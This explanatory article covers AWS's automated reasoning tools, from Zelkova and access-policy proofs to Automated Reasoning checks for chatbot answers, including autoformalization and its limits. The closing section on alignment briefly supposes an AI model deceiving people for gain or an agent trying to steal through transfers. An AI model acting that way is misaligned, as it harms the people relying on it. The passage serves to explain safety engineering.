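# Amazon's use of automated reasoning and formal methods for generative AI safety

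## Automated reasoning at Amazon before and after language models

Automated reasoning uses software to prove or disprove statements by mathematical logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, has had a group of specialists in it for more than a decade. For most of that time, they worked on the security of the cloud. In December 2024, AWS began to offer the same methods as a safeguard for generative AI, and its executives now describe them as the foundation for companies to trust AI systems to work on their own.

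Most of those AI systems are built on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to produce more text. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a conversation window. Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, usually called hallucinations. An AI agent is a language model with access to other software, so its output can issue a refund or delete a file.

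Automated reasoning begins with a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification means proving that the system meets its specification in every case the proof covers. The proof is a chain of small steps that each follow an accepted rule of logic, and a computer can both search for the proof and check it. Byron Cook, the computer scientist who founded AWS's automated reasoning group, says in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the method is appealing because a finite argument can settle a question about infinitely many cases. Kathleen Fisher, then at the research organisation RAND, gives a familiar example in the same episode. When a programmer compiles a Java program, a type checker proves that the program will not try to add a number to a function. The programmer doesn't need to know logic to benefit.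 Fisher adds that this guarantee is weak and that stronger ones take more effort, up to proofs that require a specialist with a doctorate.

### A storage rule as a formula

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. A bucket's owner can attach a policy to it, written in a special-purpose language, that specifies who may do what with the files. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020), a set of AWS slides, includes an example. The policy's first statement allows account 11112222333 to read the files in a bucket named my-bucket. The second denies everyone all access to that bucket unless the request comes from vpc-abc, a private network inside the AWS cloud. In this language, nobody has access by default, and a deny statement overrides an allow statement.

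Suppose the owner wants to be certain that no request from outside vpc-abc can ever read a file. Three conditions on a request are enough to put the question:

- A: the account is 11112222333, the action is reading, and the file is in my-bucket.
- D: the file is in my-bucket, and the network is not vpc-abc.
- O: the network is not vpc-abc.

S3 grants a request when A is true and D is false, which is written A ∧ ¬D. The owner is worried that S3 might grant a request from outside, so the question is whether any request could satisfy A ∧ ¬D ∧ O.

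An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic formulas can all be true together, can check this formula. This case can also be worked out by hand. If A is true, the file is in my-bucket. If O is true, the network is not vpc-abc. D is true exactly when both of these hold, but the formula requires D to be false. So no request satisfies the formula, whatever the account, file or network.

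With testing, the owner could send a request from a laptop at home, see S3 refuse it, and repeat this ten thousand times from other places without knowing for certain whether S3 would refuse the next request. The proof did not examine any particular request. It would also fail, as it should, if the second statement were deleted, because the formula would shrink to A ∧ O, which a request from account 11112222333 on any other network satisfies.

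Proving an access policy correct, rather than just testing it, matters most when the policy looks right. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues introduce Zelkova, AWS's tool for analyzing these policies, with the example of a university course. The policy lets everyone read everything in a storage bucket containing an exam and its answers, except that students may not read the answers. An administrator might log in as a student, find the answers locked, log in as a teaching assistant, find them open, and conclude that the policy works. But anyone on the internet who is not a student in the course can also read the answers. Zelkova would catch this because it checks whether every request the policy allows is also allowed by a second policy, which sets the limit on what the owner will accept.

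A proof method is logically sound if everything it proves follows from its premises. Backes and colleagues contrast Zelkova with the home-made scripts that some customers had used, which searched policies for suspicious patterns such as a wildcard. The scripts were unsound because they ignored how the statements in a policy interact. If a policy contains a construct that Zelkova cannot handle, or the analysis runs out of time, Zelkova returns "unknown". Soundness concerns only the step from premises to conclusion, so a sound tool can still prove something false if one of its premises is false.

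### A decade of proofs about the cloud

Cook has spent about ten years deploying automated reasoning at Amazon, according to *The Hallucination Slayer*, a Fast Company profile by Pavlus (2025). Cook came from Microsoft Research and chose AWS because everyone seemed to be moving to the cloud. Some engineers there were doubtful at first, but Pavlus reports that early discoveries won them over, including a vulnerability in the service that protects customers' encryption keys. By October 2018 the automated reasoning group had more than 20 members, many of them well known in the field, according to AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018).

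S3 Block Public Access was one of two products from this period that brought the method to ordinary customers. AWS (2018) announced it on 15 November 2018 to protect against the common accident of leaving a bucket open to the internet. With the settings on, S3 rejects any new policy that would make a bucket public, and it can restrict a bucket that already has such a policy to its owner and AWS services. S3 uses Zelkova to determine which policies count as public, as AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* explains. The protection has been on by default for every new bucket since April 2023.

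IAM Access Analyzer followed on 2 December 2019. IAM (Identity and Access Management) is the part of AWS that handles permissions. Zelkova on its own answers yes-or-no questions, so somebody has to think of the right question first. Access Analyzer instead lists who outside an account can reach what is inside it. *Stratified abstraction of access control policies* describes how its engine reduces a complicated policy to a few positive statements about who has access. AWS (2019) said that the tool determines "all possible access paths allowed by a resource policy", and called the approach "provable security".

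Permissions were nearly ideal for proof. The policy language was formal from the start, with a fixed meaning for every construct, so Backes and colleagues could translate policies into formulas without guessing what a customer meant. Requests are also well defined. Each has an account, an action and a file, plus some optional details such as the network. AWS also runs the software that enforces the policies, so it knows the system's rules firsthand. In SiliconANGLE's *How automated reasoning is making enterprise operations more secure* (2019), Neha Rungta, an engineer in Cook's group, pointed out that the tool needs no logs or records of past access because it works from the configuration and the encoded rules alone.

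Zelkova was also fast. The problem it solves is extremely hard in the worst case, because wildcards in file names can interact in complicated ways, but real policies turned out to be much easier. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a random sample of one million questions within 160 milliseconds, and AWS services were already calling it millions of times a day.

Even here, people had to decide what "public" meant, because nothing in the policy language determines how many strangers must have access before a bucket is public. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes part of AWS's definition, under which a policy counts as public if, among other conditions, it admits more than a set number of internet addresses. A verdict of "not public" is therefore a theorem about that definition, and a policy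 that admits slightly fewer addresses than the threshold passes this part of the test. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line.

Proofs also rest on assumptions about the underlying hardware. Cook says on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that a proof that a program is correct typically assumes that the microprocessor is correct. One could also prove the microprocessor correct, but that proof would assume something about physics.

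### When the rules are in ordinary language

Customers prompted Amazon to apply automated reasoning to generative AI. Banks and investment funds had come to value provable security, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they wanted something comparable for chatbots. Pavlus dates the first prototype to the summer of 2023 and says it translated a company's written policy, such as its rules on leave, and the chatbot's answer into logic. A solver then calculated whether the two agreed.

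The storage example needs neither translation. A storage request arrives with its fields filled in, but when an employee asks a chatbot "I started in March, can I take two weeks off in August?", software must work out which facts in the sentence matter and which are missing. The handbook is also hard to translate because it was written for people, who can ask a colleague what a vague clause means.

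This translation step is called autoformalization, and a language model performs it. A system that combines a language model or another neural network with a logical method of this kind is called neurosymbolic. The division of labour is sensible because language models handle loose wording well and solvers apply rules without error. But the solver's soundness doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct. If the language model drops an exception from the leave policy, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong rule.

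When Werner Vogels asked Cook about the biggest challenges in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026), Cook listed "getting autoformalization right" first. Cook then said that groups of people struggle to agree on rules and what they mean, as Amazon found when it tried to define the details of its own policy language. Cook also mentioned the amount of computation needed, since the underlying problems are hard at best and in some applications no algorithm can solve all of them. In AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024), Rungta said that knowing the rules for a complex system are right takes a great deal of work, and added, "You don't have the rules of the entire world."

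AWS released a preview of the resulting service, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), on 3 December 2024 and made it generally available on 6 August 2025. ARc checks a chatbot's answers. On 1 December 2026, Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that AWS had announced AWS Greenlight, which applies rules to agents' actions. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Greenlight was in preview that week.

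### Logic as AI safety

Amazon's leaders make large claims for this work. Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president in charge of AI agents, described ARc as "a new milestone in AI safety" in a LinkedIn post that Pavlus quotes. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, called it "game-changing". In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised customers "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. At general release, in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised that responses "adhere to defined business rules and domain knowledge". That promise is narrower, because a response can follow a company's encoded rules and still be false if the company encoded them badly or the rules have since changed.

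*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Garman, speaking at the company's annual conference, said an agent that errs in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly. He is roughly right, since 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is nearly 37%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error makes the whole task fail. An agent that notices and repairs some of its mistakes would do better. Still, small error rates add up over long tasks, so it is easy to see why a company would want to make some steps impossible rather than merely unlikely.

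In an opinion piece for Fortune, Cook (2025) advised companies to invest in automated reasoning so that they can "safely scale AI and agent adoption". In the interview with Werner Vogels, Cook called neurosymbolic AI the only way to deliver the trust that customers need. This is a strong claim from a vendor, and the interview contains no comparison with other methods. Some competitors don't use a logical solver. Pavlus mentions PromptQL, which relies on leading language models to reason and to translate business processes into an internal language that people can audit.

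The claim rests on Cook's view that "the definition of good and bad behavior is a specification". Once somebody has written the specification, software can try to prove that a system meets it. This approach suits a bank that wants to keep one department's data away from another, but it is less useful where nobody can write down in advance what the system should do.

Researchers who work on AI safety often use the term differently, to mean alignment research, which is the study of what a model is disposed to do and pursue, and how to test and change this. An alignment researcher might study whether a model deceives people when it has something to gain, then alter its training to make it more honest. ARc doesn't change the model that writes the answers, so a company could replace that model and keep the same rules and solver. Likewise, if a bank's software blocks every transfer above a certain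 sum, the block works equally well on an agent that made an innocent mistake and on one that was trying to steal, but the bank can't tell from the block which of the two it has.

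## Turning a written policy into logical rules

Before ARc can check a chatbot's answer, it needs the company's policy as a set of formulas. The service's Policy Model Creator uses a language model to draft them, and the company's experts can then correct the draft. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, describes both stages.

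### From a document to a policy model

The result is a policy model, which has three parts. The variables stand for facts that matter to the policy, such as whether a passenger travelled, and each has an English description. The datatypes list the values that some variables can take, such as the possible reasons for a disrupted flight. The rules are formulas that connect the variables. The creator writes them in SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers. SMT-LIB puts each operator before the terms it applies to.

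An and colleagues use an invented park's price list as an example. Admission in the low season costs 75% of the regular fee, which becomes:

`(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`

In words, if it is the low season, then the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee. The park also lets visitors pay up to half of their "final admission" with credits. The rule for this is:

`(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount)`

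Under the translated rule, twice the credits may not exceed the fee after discounts, and the variable's description defines that fee as the amount before tax. The price list's term "final admission" could also have meant the price including tax, so the translation settles a detail that the list leaves open.

The creator first splits a document into spans of text because language models reason less well when a text is long or full of irrelevant detail. For each span, a language model picks out the statements that it can formalize and writes datatypes, variables and rules for them. It refers to the span's earlier declarations so that it doesn't define the same thing twice. If the output breaks the grammar of SMT-LIB, for example because a bracket is missing, the creator sends the faulty lines back to the language model with the reason for the failure. This repair loop only catches malformed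 formulas. It would miss the error if the language model turned "at least five hours" into "more than five hours", because the resulting formula is still well formed.

At this point each span has its own small vocabulary. One might have a variable called refundEligible and another one called entitledToRefund. To merge the vocabularies, the creator computes an embedding for each variable, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then groups the variables by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows, which equals 1 when they point the same way. The creator combines each group into a single variable and gives different names to variables that share a name but belong to different groups. It then rewrites all the rules in the merged vocabulary and drops exact duplicates.

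Merging variables can miss duplicates or combine variables that mean different things. If refundEligible and entitledToRefund stay separate, a rule about one doesn't apply to the other, and the solver will miss consequences that any reader would draw. If the creator merges the scheduled departure time with the actual one, the policy can no longer represent delays. A stricter similarity threshold makes false merges rarer but missed merges more common.

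The creator uses only a small part of SMT-LIB. Its rules can contain true-or-false facts, numbers, arithmetic and lists of named values, but not "for every" or "there is". An and colleagues chose this limit because policies written for people rarely need anything more complicated. That seems right for a staff handbook, which mostly concerns one employee at a time. But some instructions can't be expressed in any logic. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), Infotech analyst Shashi Bellamkonda says that a finance department can set a ceiling for refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers.

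An and colleagues also ran the creator on a document of 274 pages, each about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). It produced 600 datatypes, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, and these numbers grew smoothly with the length of the text. The experiment measured the policy model's size, not its accuracy. At one minute per rule, a person would need more than 24 hours to read them all.

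### Looking for mistakes in the draft

The first version may well contain errors and omissions, so the service offers several ways to find them. A linter, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, looks for variables and types that no rule uses, rules that contradict each other, and disconnected sets of rules. An unused variable can mean that the language model declared a fact but left out the rule that needed it. A disconnected set of rules may result from a missed merge.

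People can also read the rules. Experts see them in SMT-LIB, and everyone else sees structured English such as "if … then …", which the software produces from templates to avoid language model errors. A reader who objects to a rule can explain why in ordinary language, and a language model then edits the policy model. An and colleagues say that inspection gives strong guarantees if somebody carefully reviews every rule, but that this is hard when many complex rules interact. Readers are good at spotting a rule that misstates the policy, but they are more likely to overlook a missing one, because even a list of 1,467 rules doesn't show what was left out.

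A test written by a person pairs a question and answer, or a single statement, with the verdict ARc should return. It can expose a missing rule if somebody thought of a case where the rule matters. When a test fails, the error might be in the policy model or in ARc's translation of the test.

The solver can also generate tests. It systematically explores the combinations of facts that the rules allow, and a person judges whether each result matches the intent of the policy. Because these tests start out as formulas, a mismatch can't result from a mistranslated question, so it indicates a problem in the policy model. The tests are useful for finding combinations that nobody would have thought of. But the solver can only vary facts that have variables. If the language model never created a variable for a requirement to apply within 30 days, no generated test will involve the deadline.

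AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes two workflows, added in June 2026, that automate some of the repairs. One works out which changes to the policy model would make a customer's tests pass. The other rewrites variable descriptions and type definitions for customers whose questions and answers often produce ambiguous translations. It can help when two variables overlap in meaning, but it cannot determine what an unclear policy was supposed to mean.

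Once automatic repair has fitted the rules to a set of tests, passing those tests provides little evidence that the rules handle other cases correctly. If a customer wrote down the wrong expected verdict, the mistake ends up in the rules. Customers would benefit from keeping some tests out of the repair, as An and colleagues did with about a third of theirs when they tried the process on an airline's refund policy.

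### An airline's refund policy

The airline was Ryanair. Its policy begins with a broad statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists special circumstances in which they may get one after all. A human reader has little trouble with this, because people expect an exception to override a general statement. The creator turned the two passages into separate rules. Let F mean that the flight operated, T that the passenger travelled, B that the airline denied the passenger boarding, and R that the passenger is eligible for a refund. The rules were:

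- F ∧ ¬T → ¬R
- B → R

An and colleagues then tested an answer that told a passenger in this position, with F and B true and T false, that a refund was due. The general rule makes R false, but the exception makes it true. ARc returned the finding Impossible, which here meant that the facts in the question contradicted the policy model, and listed the two rules that caused the contradiction. One repair is to write the exception into the general rule, which becomes F ∧ ¬T ∧ ¬B → ¬R. The other special circumstances need to be added in the same way.

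This conflict appeared only in response to a particular question. A solver that only checks whether all the rules can be true together would not detect it, because both rules are true of a passenger who boarded and travelled as planned. In Amazon's storage policy language, deny statements take precedence in such conflicts, but the rules in a policy model have no ranking. An and colleagues mention an alternative, Catala, a programming language for statutes with built-in support for general rules with exceptions.

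The five-hour clause in the same policy is harder to repair. A passenger "may be entitled for a refund" if the flight leaves at least five hours late. In other cases the document makes a refund conditional on not having travelled, but this clause doesn't include that condition. With H for a delay of five hours or more, the clause could mean H → R or H ∧ ¬T → R. The two readings give different results for a passenger who waited six hours and then flew. Even a better language model couldn't determine which one Ryanair intended, because the text doesn't specify it, so somebody at the airline has to decide.

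An and colleagues found other gaps like this, such as what happens when someone dies on the day of travel rather than before it. They spent several hours revising the policy model, and ARc then approved fewer incorrect answers and more correct ones on a small set of questions.

### Rules that are consistent and wrong

A policy model can mislead even if the solver works perfectly. The policy may be wrong, perhaps because somebody typed five hours instead of three. If the policy is ambiguous, a faithful translation of one reading may not be what the company intended. The translation may also be unfaithful, as it was for the passenger denied boarding, where a clear enough document was turned into unclear rules.

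A consistency check finds some mistakes of each kind. Suppose the document contains both the mistyped five-hour clause and another clause that grants a refund after three hours. These don't contradict each other, since "refund after at least five hours" and "refund after at least three hours" can both be true. The check will find the mistake only if the document also refuses refunds for delays of less than five hours, because then a four-hour delay leads to both verdicts. The check can also reveal an ambiguity. Suppose the creator reads the delay clause as H → R, and another rule denies refunds to everyone who travelled. A question about the passenger who waited and then flew will return Impossible, and somebody will probably look at the clause again. Without that other rule, the check accepts either reading.

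A consistency check can't reveal that the language model skipped a paragraph of the policy, because deleting a rule from a consistent set always leaves a consistent set. Language models also draft the rules in AWS Greenlight. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says of that system that mathematics can show only that a rulebook is consistent with itself, not that it is right. Even a perfect translation of the handbook would miss the part of the policy that, according to Dickson, most companies keep in the heads of a few long-serving employees or in exceptions that nobody recorded.

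### Can anyone be sure of the translation?

In IEEE Spectrum in December 2026, André Platzer objected that one can never be certain that software has translated English correctly. Platzer is a professor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology whose research interests, according to *Platzer CV* (2022), include logic, theorem proving and formal methods. One argument for this view is that a solver can prove two formulas equivalent because both have exact meanings. An English sentence doesn't come with an exact meaning, so the solver has nothing definite to compare the formula with.

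Human programmers have the same problem. Someone who builds a refund calculator from Ryanair's policy also has to translate English into rules, and may never notice that the five-hour clause has two readings. This is a fair defence of ARc when comparing it with ordinary software, but it doesn't justify AWS's early promise to prove responses accurate, because the proof starts only after the translation.

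A company could also declare that the formal rules are the policy and the English version is only a summary. The rules could then not misstate the policy. A bank could do this with its internal limits, but an airline would find it harder because its customers bought their tickets under the English text.

Software can catch many bad translations even if it can't certify good ones. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a method that doesn't need a correct translation to compare against. A language model translates a rule into logic. A separate call to the model translates the formula back into English without seeing the original, and another call turns that English into logic again. An SMT solver then looks for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If it finds one, a language model identifies which step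 went wrong and the system redoes it, up to three times.

They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first the two formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Repairs raised this to 79% to 86%, and to more than 90% for GPT-5.2's translations when Claude diagnosed the errors. Rules with exception clauses were among those that kept failing. The English version often restated the exception as a positive rule, and translating that back into logic reversed its meaning.

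Agreement between the two formulas is only indirect evidence of a good translation. If the language model drops a condition when it first translates a rule into logic, the English version and the second formula will probably lack it too, so the formulas will match even though both are wrong. To see how often meaning was lost, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small, separate language model compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. When each translating model diagnosed its own errors, the two texts appeared unrelated or contradictory for 57 of the 378 translations that passed the solver's check (15%), and for 23 of the 75 that didn't (31%).

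That comparison is unreliable on legal text, so one of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's translations without knowing which had passed. In this small sample, 13 of the 14 that had passed were faithful, but so were eight of the 11 that had failed, which means most of the failures were false alarms. The other four translations, one that had passed and three that had failed, each had only a detail wrong.

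The round trip would probably have missed the conflict in Ryanair's policy because it handles one rule at a time, and each of the two refund rules is a reasonable translation of its own passage. The mistake was treating the passages as independent. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that for a text with many cross-references, the round trip would have to handle connected rules in groups.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) compares statements about computer code with their formulas clause by clause. It checks the match in both directions, so a dropped condition should show up as a clause with no counterpart, even where a round trip would have repeated the omission. But a language model still has to judge whether two clauses correspond.

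*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a language model's logical formula for a sentence without using a language model to decide whether it is correct. The program analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-built description of English, and derives the possible readings as formulas. "Every student read a book" has two readings, since the students may have read different books or all the same one. An SMT solver then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of the readings. If one matches, the program certifies the formula. If none matches, it rejects the formula when it has searched all the readings it can handle, and abstains when the search is incomplete.

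Clark and Katz tested the program on 2,000 long sentences, each paired with either a correct formula or one with a single deliberate error. It classified every pair correctly. The best language model they tried as a judge scored 74%, where guessing would score 50%, and a clause-by-clause check adapted from Liu and colleagues scored 64%. The language models they used were small, so leading ones might do much better. On three standard sets of reasoning puzzles, the program accepted a problem only if it could certify every sentence. All its answers were correct, but it answered only 26% of the problems in one set, 57% in another and 70% in the third.

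The program's few disagreements with the answer key show why Platzer's objection still applies. The grammar allows "some A is not P" to mean "no A is P", which is a possible structure but rarely what a speaker intends. The program could therefore certify "no ticket is refundable" as a translation of "some tickets are not refundable". Its certificates are reliable only if people would accept every reading the grammar produces. The program also covers only a limited part of English, and its logic has no arithmetic, so it couldn't express the park's 75% rule. ARc has arithmetic but no "every" or "some", and the two systems couldn't simply be combined.

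None of these checks can decide what an ambiguous clause should mean, but software can help people notice the ambiguity. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine leading language models formalize ten provisions of EU law. A solver then searched for cases in which two versions of a provision gave different results, and the researchers turned some of these cases into concrete stories for a legal expert to examine. Versions with a similar structure did not reliably give more similar results, so comparing the formulas by eye would have been a poor way to find the differences. Some of the disagreements matched controversies among legal commentators.

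In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar role for lawyers. They found that language models translating legal text invented premises, left out constraints and used terms inconsistently. When the text alone doesn't settle a case, they propose that software find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle it and ask the lawyer whether to accept them. Reviewing those assumptions is much less work than writing down all the background knowledge in advance.

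ARc already compares several translations when it checks a chatbot's answer, but An and colleagues describe translating the policy itself only once and then vetting the result. Several independent translations of Ryanair's policy might well have differed on the five-hour clause. The solver could then have generated a question for the airline to answer: does a passenger who waited six hours and then flew get a refund?

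## Checking a chatbot's answer against the rules

Once a company has vetted its policy model, ARc can check a chatbot's answers against it using what An and colleagues call the Answer Verifier. Several language models translate the question and answer into logic, and an SMT solver then checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

### From a conversation to an if-then statement

The Answer Verifier turns a question and its answer into one or more pairs, each with premises P and a conclusion C. The premises are the facts of the case, and the conclusion is what the answer claims about it. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a full-time employee who has been with a company for 18 months asks whether they can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The translation is:

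- P: isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18
- C: eligibleForParentalLeave = true

The policy model has a rule for this:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

Both conditions of the rule hold, so the conclusion follows.

The language models can use only the policy model's variables, which they choose by reading the variables' English descriptions. If the employee had written "2 years" and the description of tenureMonths were just "How long the employee has worked", a language model might record 2 instead of 24, or leave the variable out. AWS therefore advises customers to include the unit and the conversion in the description. It also tells customers who are sure of their rules to suspect the translation first when a finding looks wrong.

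### Agreement among three translations

To catch translation errors, ARc has three language models translate the same text independently. A solver then checks whether the translations mean the same thing, even if they are written differently. For example, "more than 12" and "at least 13" are the same condition for a whole number of months.

Each pair gets a confidence score, which is the share of the translations that support it. An and colleagues count a translation T as supporting a pair if it meets two conditions:

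- T entails "if P then C", meaning that this statement is true whenever T is.
- T does not entail that P is false.

The second condition is needed because, in logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Suppose one model's translation is just "the employee works part-time", and the premise in another model's pair is that the employee works full-time. The first translation contradicts that premise, so it entails both "if full-time, then eligible" and "if full-time, then not eligible". Without the second condition, it would count as support for both.

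A translation can also support a pair that it doesn't match exactly. Suppose two models produce "if full-time with 18 months' service, then eligible", and the third leaves out the length of service and produces "if full-time, then eligible". The third model's statement entails the other one, so the pair that includes the 18 months scores 3/3. The third model's pair scores only 1/3, because the other two translations don't cover employees with a different length of service.

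The default threshold is three out of three. When a pair falls below the threshold, ARc reports that the translation is ambiguous, so the third model's error would trigger this report even though the correct pair had full support. Customers can lower the threshold, which produces fewer reports of ambiguity but lets more wrong translations through. AWS recommends improving the variable descriptions instead.

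A score of 1.0 means only that the models agreed. Three models given the same vague description may well misinterpret it in the same way.

### The seven findings

The solver next combines each pair with M, the rules of the policy model. The table lists the seven possible findings, and ARc returns the first whose condition holds. The symbol ⊨ means "entails". Most of the examples come from AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*.

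| Finding | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is over the size limit | An answer with hundreds of connected claims about staff benefits |
| TranslationAmbiguous | The confidence score is below the threshold | "Can they take leave?", with no clue who "they" are |
| NoTranslations | The language models can't express the text in the policy model's variables | A question about the weather, when the policy covers staff benefits |
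| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | An employee claims to be both full-time and part-time |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The chatbot promises leave after three months, but the policy requires a year |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The chatbot promises leave after 18 months, and a year is the only requirement |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows from M ∧ P | The chatbot promises leave after two years, but the policy also requires a form |

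To check whether an answer is Valid, the solver looks for a case in which M and P are true and C is false. If there is none, the conclusion follows. The same kind of search showed that no outsider could read the files in the storage bucket. To check whether the answer is Invalid, the solver looks for a case in which M, P and C are all true. If there is none, the finding is Invalid. If the solver finds both cases, the finding is Satisfiable, and ARc returns them to show what the answer depends on.

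The check for Impossible has to come before the checks for Invalid and Valid. When the rules contradict the premises, no case makes both M and P true, so both searches fail. Without that first check, the answer to the passenger whom Ryanair's policy both refused and granted a refund would have been both Valid and Invalid.

The Invalid example in the table needs more than the leave rule shown earlier. Someone who reads "employees with a year of service get parental leave" will assume that other employees don't. The formula doesn't include that assumption. It makes people with more than 12 months eligible and leaves everyone else open, so if the chatbot promised leave to someone with three months, the solver would return Satisfiable. To get Invalid, the policy model also needs a rule in the other direction:

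`(=> eligibleForParentalLeave (> tenureMonths 12))`

AWS tells customers not to show users an Invalid answer, but for a Satisfiable answer, one option it suggests is showing it with a warning that it may be incomplete. If the second rule is missing, a plainly wrong promise could reach the employee with only that warning.

### The park visitor with $35.40

An and colleagues use their invented park to show how an answer can depend on something that nobody mentioned. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit in the low season, and the chatbot says that it isn't. These are the park's prices:

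- Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that.
- Seniors get a 40% discount, but the park charges a $10 processing fee whenever a discount applies.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their admission with credits worth $1 each. They buy credits in blocks of five for $3. For anyone who uses credits, the discount is at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

The three translations agree. The premises are that the visitor is a senior, that it is the low season and that the visitor has $35.40. The conclusion is that the visitor can't enter. Here is the cost with and without credits:

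| Step | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Money spent before tax | $32.50 | $9 for credits and $23.125 in cash, or $32.125 |
| Money spent after tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

With credits, the smaller discount raises the fee by $5.625, but the visitor saves $6 by getting $15 of admission for $9. That is just enough to bring the total under $35.40. No other number of credits works. With ten, the visit would cost $37.5375, and 20 would be more than half of the admission.

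ARc returns Satisfiable. It gives one scenario without credits, in which the visitor can't enter, and one with three blocks of credits, in which the visitor can.

An and colleagues also gave the price list, the question and the answer to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two language models from Anthropic, and asked whether the answer was valid. Both said it was. They correctly calculated the price of $35.75, noticed that credits would reduce the discount, and concluded that credits couldn't help. Neither calculated the price with credits. Both models date from 2025, and the researchers built this single example themselves, so it can't show how often a current model would make this mistake.

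Satisfiable is a mild verdict here. In ordinary English the chatbot's answer is wrong, because the visitor asked whether they could get in and there is a way to do it. ARc treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visit, although the visitor can choose it. A rule that captured this choice would have to say that *there is* a number of credits that makes the visit affordable, and ARc's rules can't contain "there is". The opposite answer, that $35.40 is enough, would therefore also be Satisfiable. Still, ARc did not approve the wrong answer, and its second scenario contains what the chatbot needs to correct it.

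The calculation also depends on what "final expense" means. An and colleagues apply the tax to the money the visitor spends. If the park instead taxed the full admission of $38.125, the visitor with 15 credits would owe $3.8125 in tax and pay $35.9375 in total. With the other rules unchanged, $35.40 would then be too little with or without credits, and the chatbot's answer would be Valid.

### Valid, true and harmless

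A Valid finding means that the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy model. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes such a response as "proven correct given the premises and your policy rules". The answer can still be false if the premises or the rules are wrong.

If the employee who asked about parental leave had worked at the company for eight months but typed 18 by mistake, ARc would still label the chatbot's "yes" Valid, even though it is false. ARc has only the conversation, not the company's personnel records. It would have correctly proved that a full-time employee with 18 months' service is eligible, but the employee would see only the word "yes".

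The chatbot can also introduce the false fact. One of AWS's examples of a Valid response is "You qualify for parental leave since you've worked here for 18 months". Suppose the employee never mentioned how long they had worked there and the chatbot made the number up. According to AWS, the translation step decides what counts as a premise, and premises can come from the response as well as the question. The invented 18 months could therefore become a premise, and ARc would then find the hallucinated answer Valid. Since each finding lists its premises, a company could guard against this by having its software compare them with personnel records.

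ARc can reach the wrong verdict when the facts are stated correctly but the rules are wrong. Suppose the company raises the requirement to 24 months and nobody updates the policy model. ARc then finds a chatbot's answer Valid if it wrongly promises leave after 18 months, and Invalid if it follows the new handbook and correctly tells the employee to wait.

A badly formed rule can do more damage. AWS warns against writing eligibleForParentalLeave as a rule with no condition. Such a rule makes everyone eligible, so an answer of "yes" would be rated Valid even for someone who joined the company yesterday.

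Some parts of a conversation never reach the solver. In another of AWS's examples, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy model has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the claim may come out as Valid. AWS expects ARc would probably list the fake note among the premises it couldn't translate, but that only helps if somebody has written software that checks the list.

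An answer can be Valid and true but still harmful. Suppose a bank lets callers reset a password by giving a date of birth and a postcode, and a chatbot explains this to a fraudster. A chatbot that overstates the park's admission fee by one cent, however, gives an Invalid answer that harms practically nobody. An answer that describes the leave policy correctly and then insults the employee could still be Valid, because a leave policy has no variable for insults.

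### What happens after a finding

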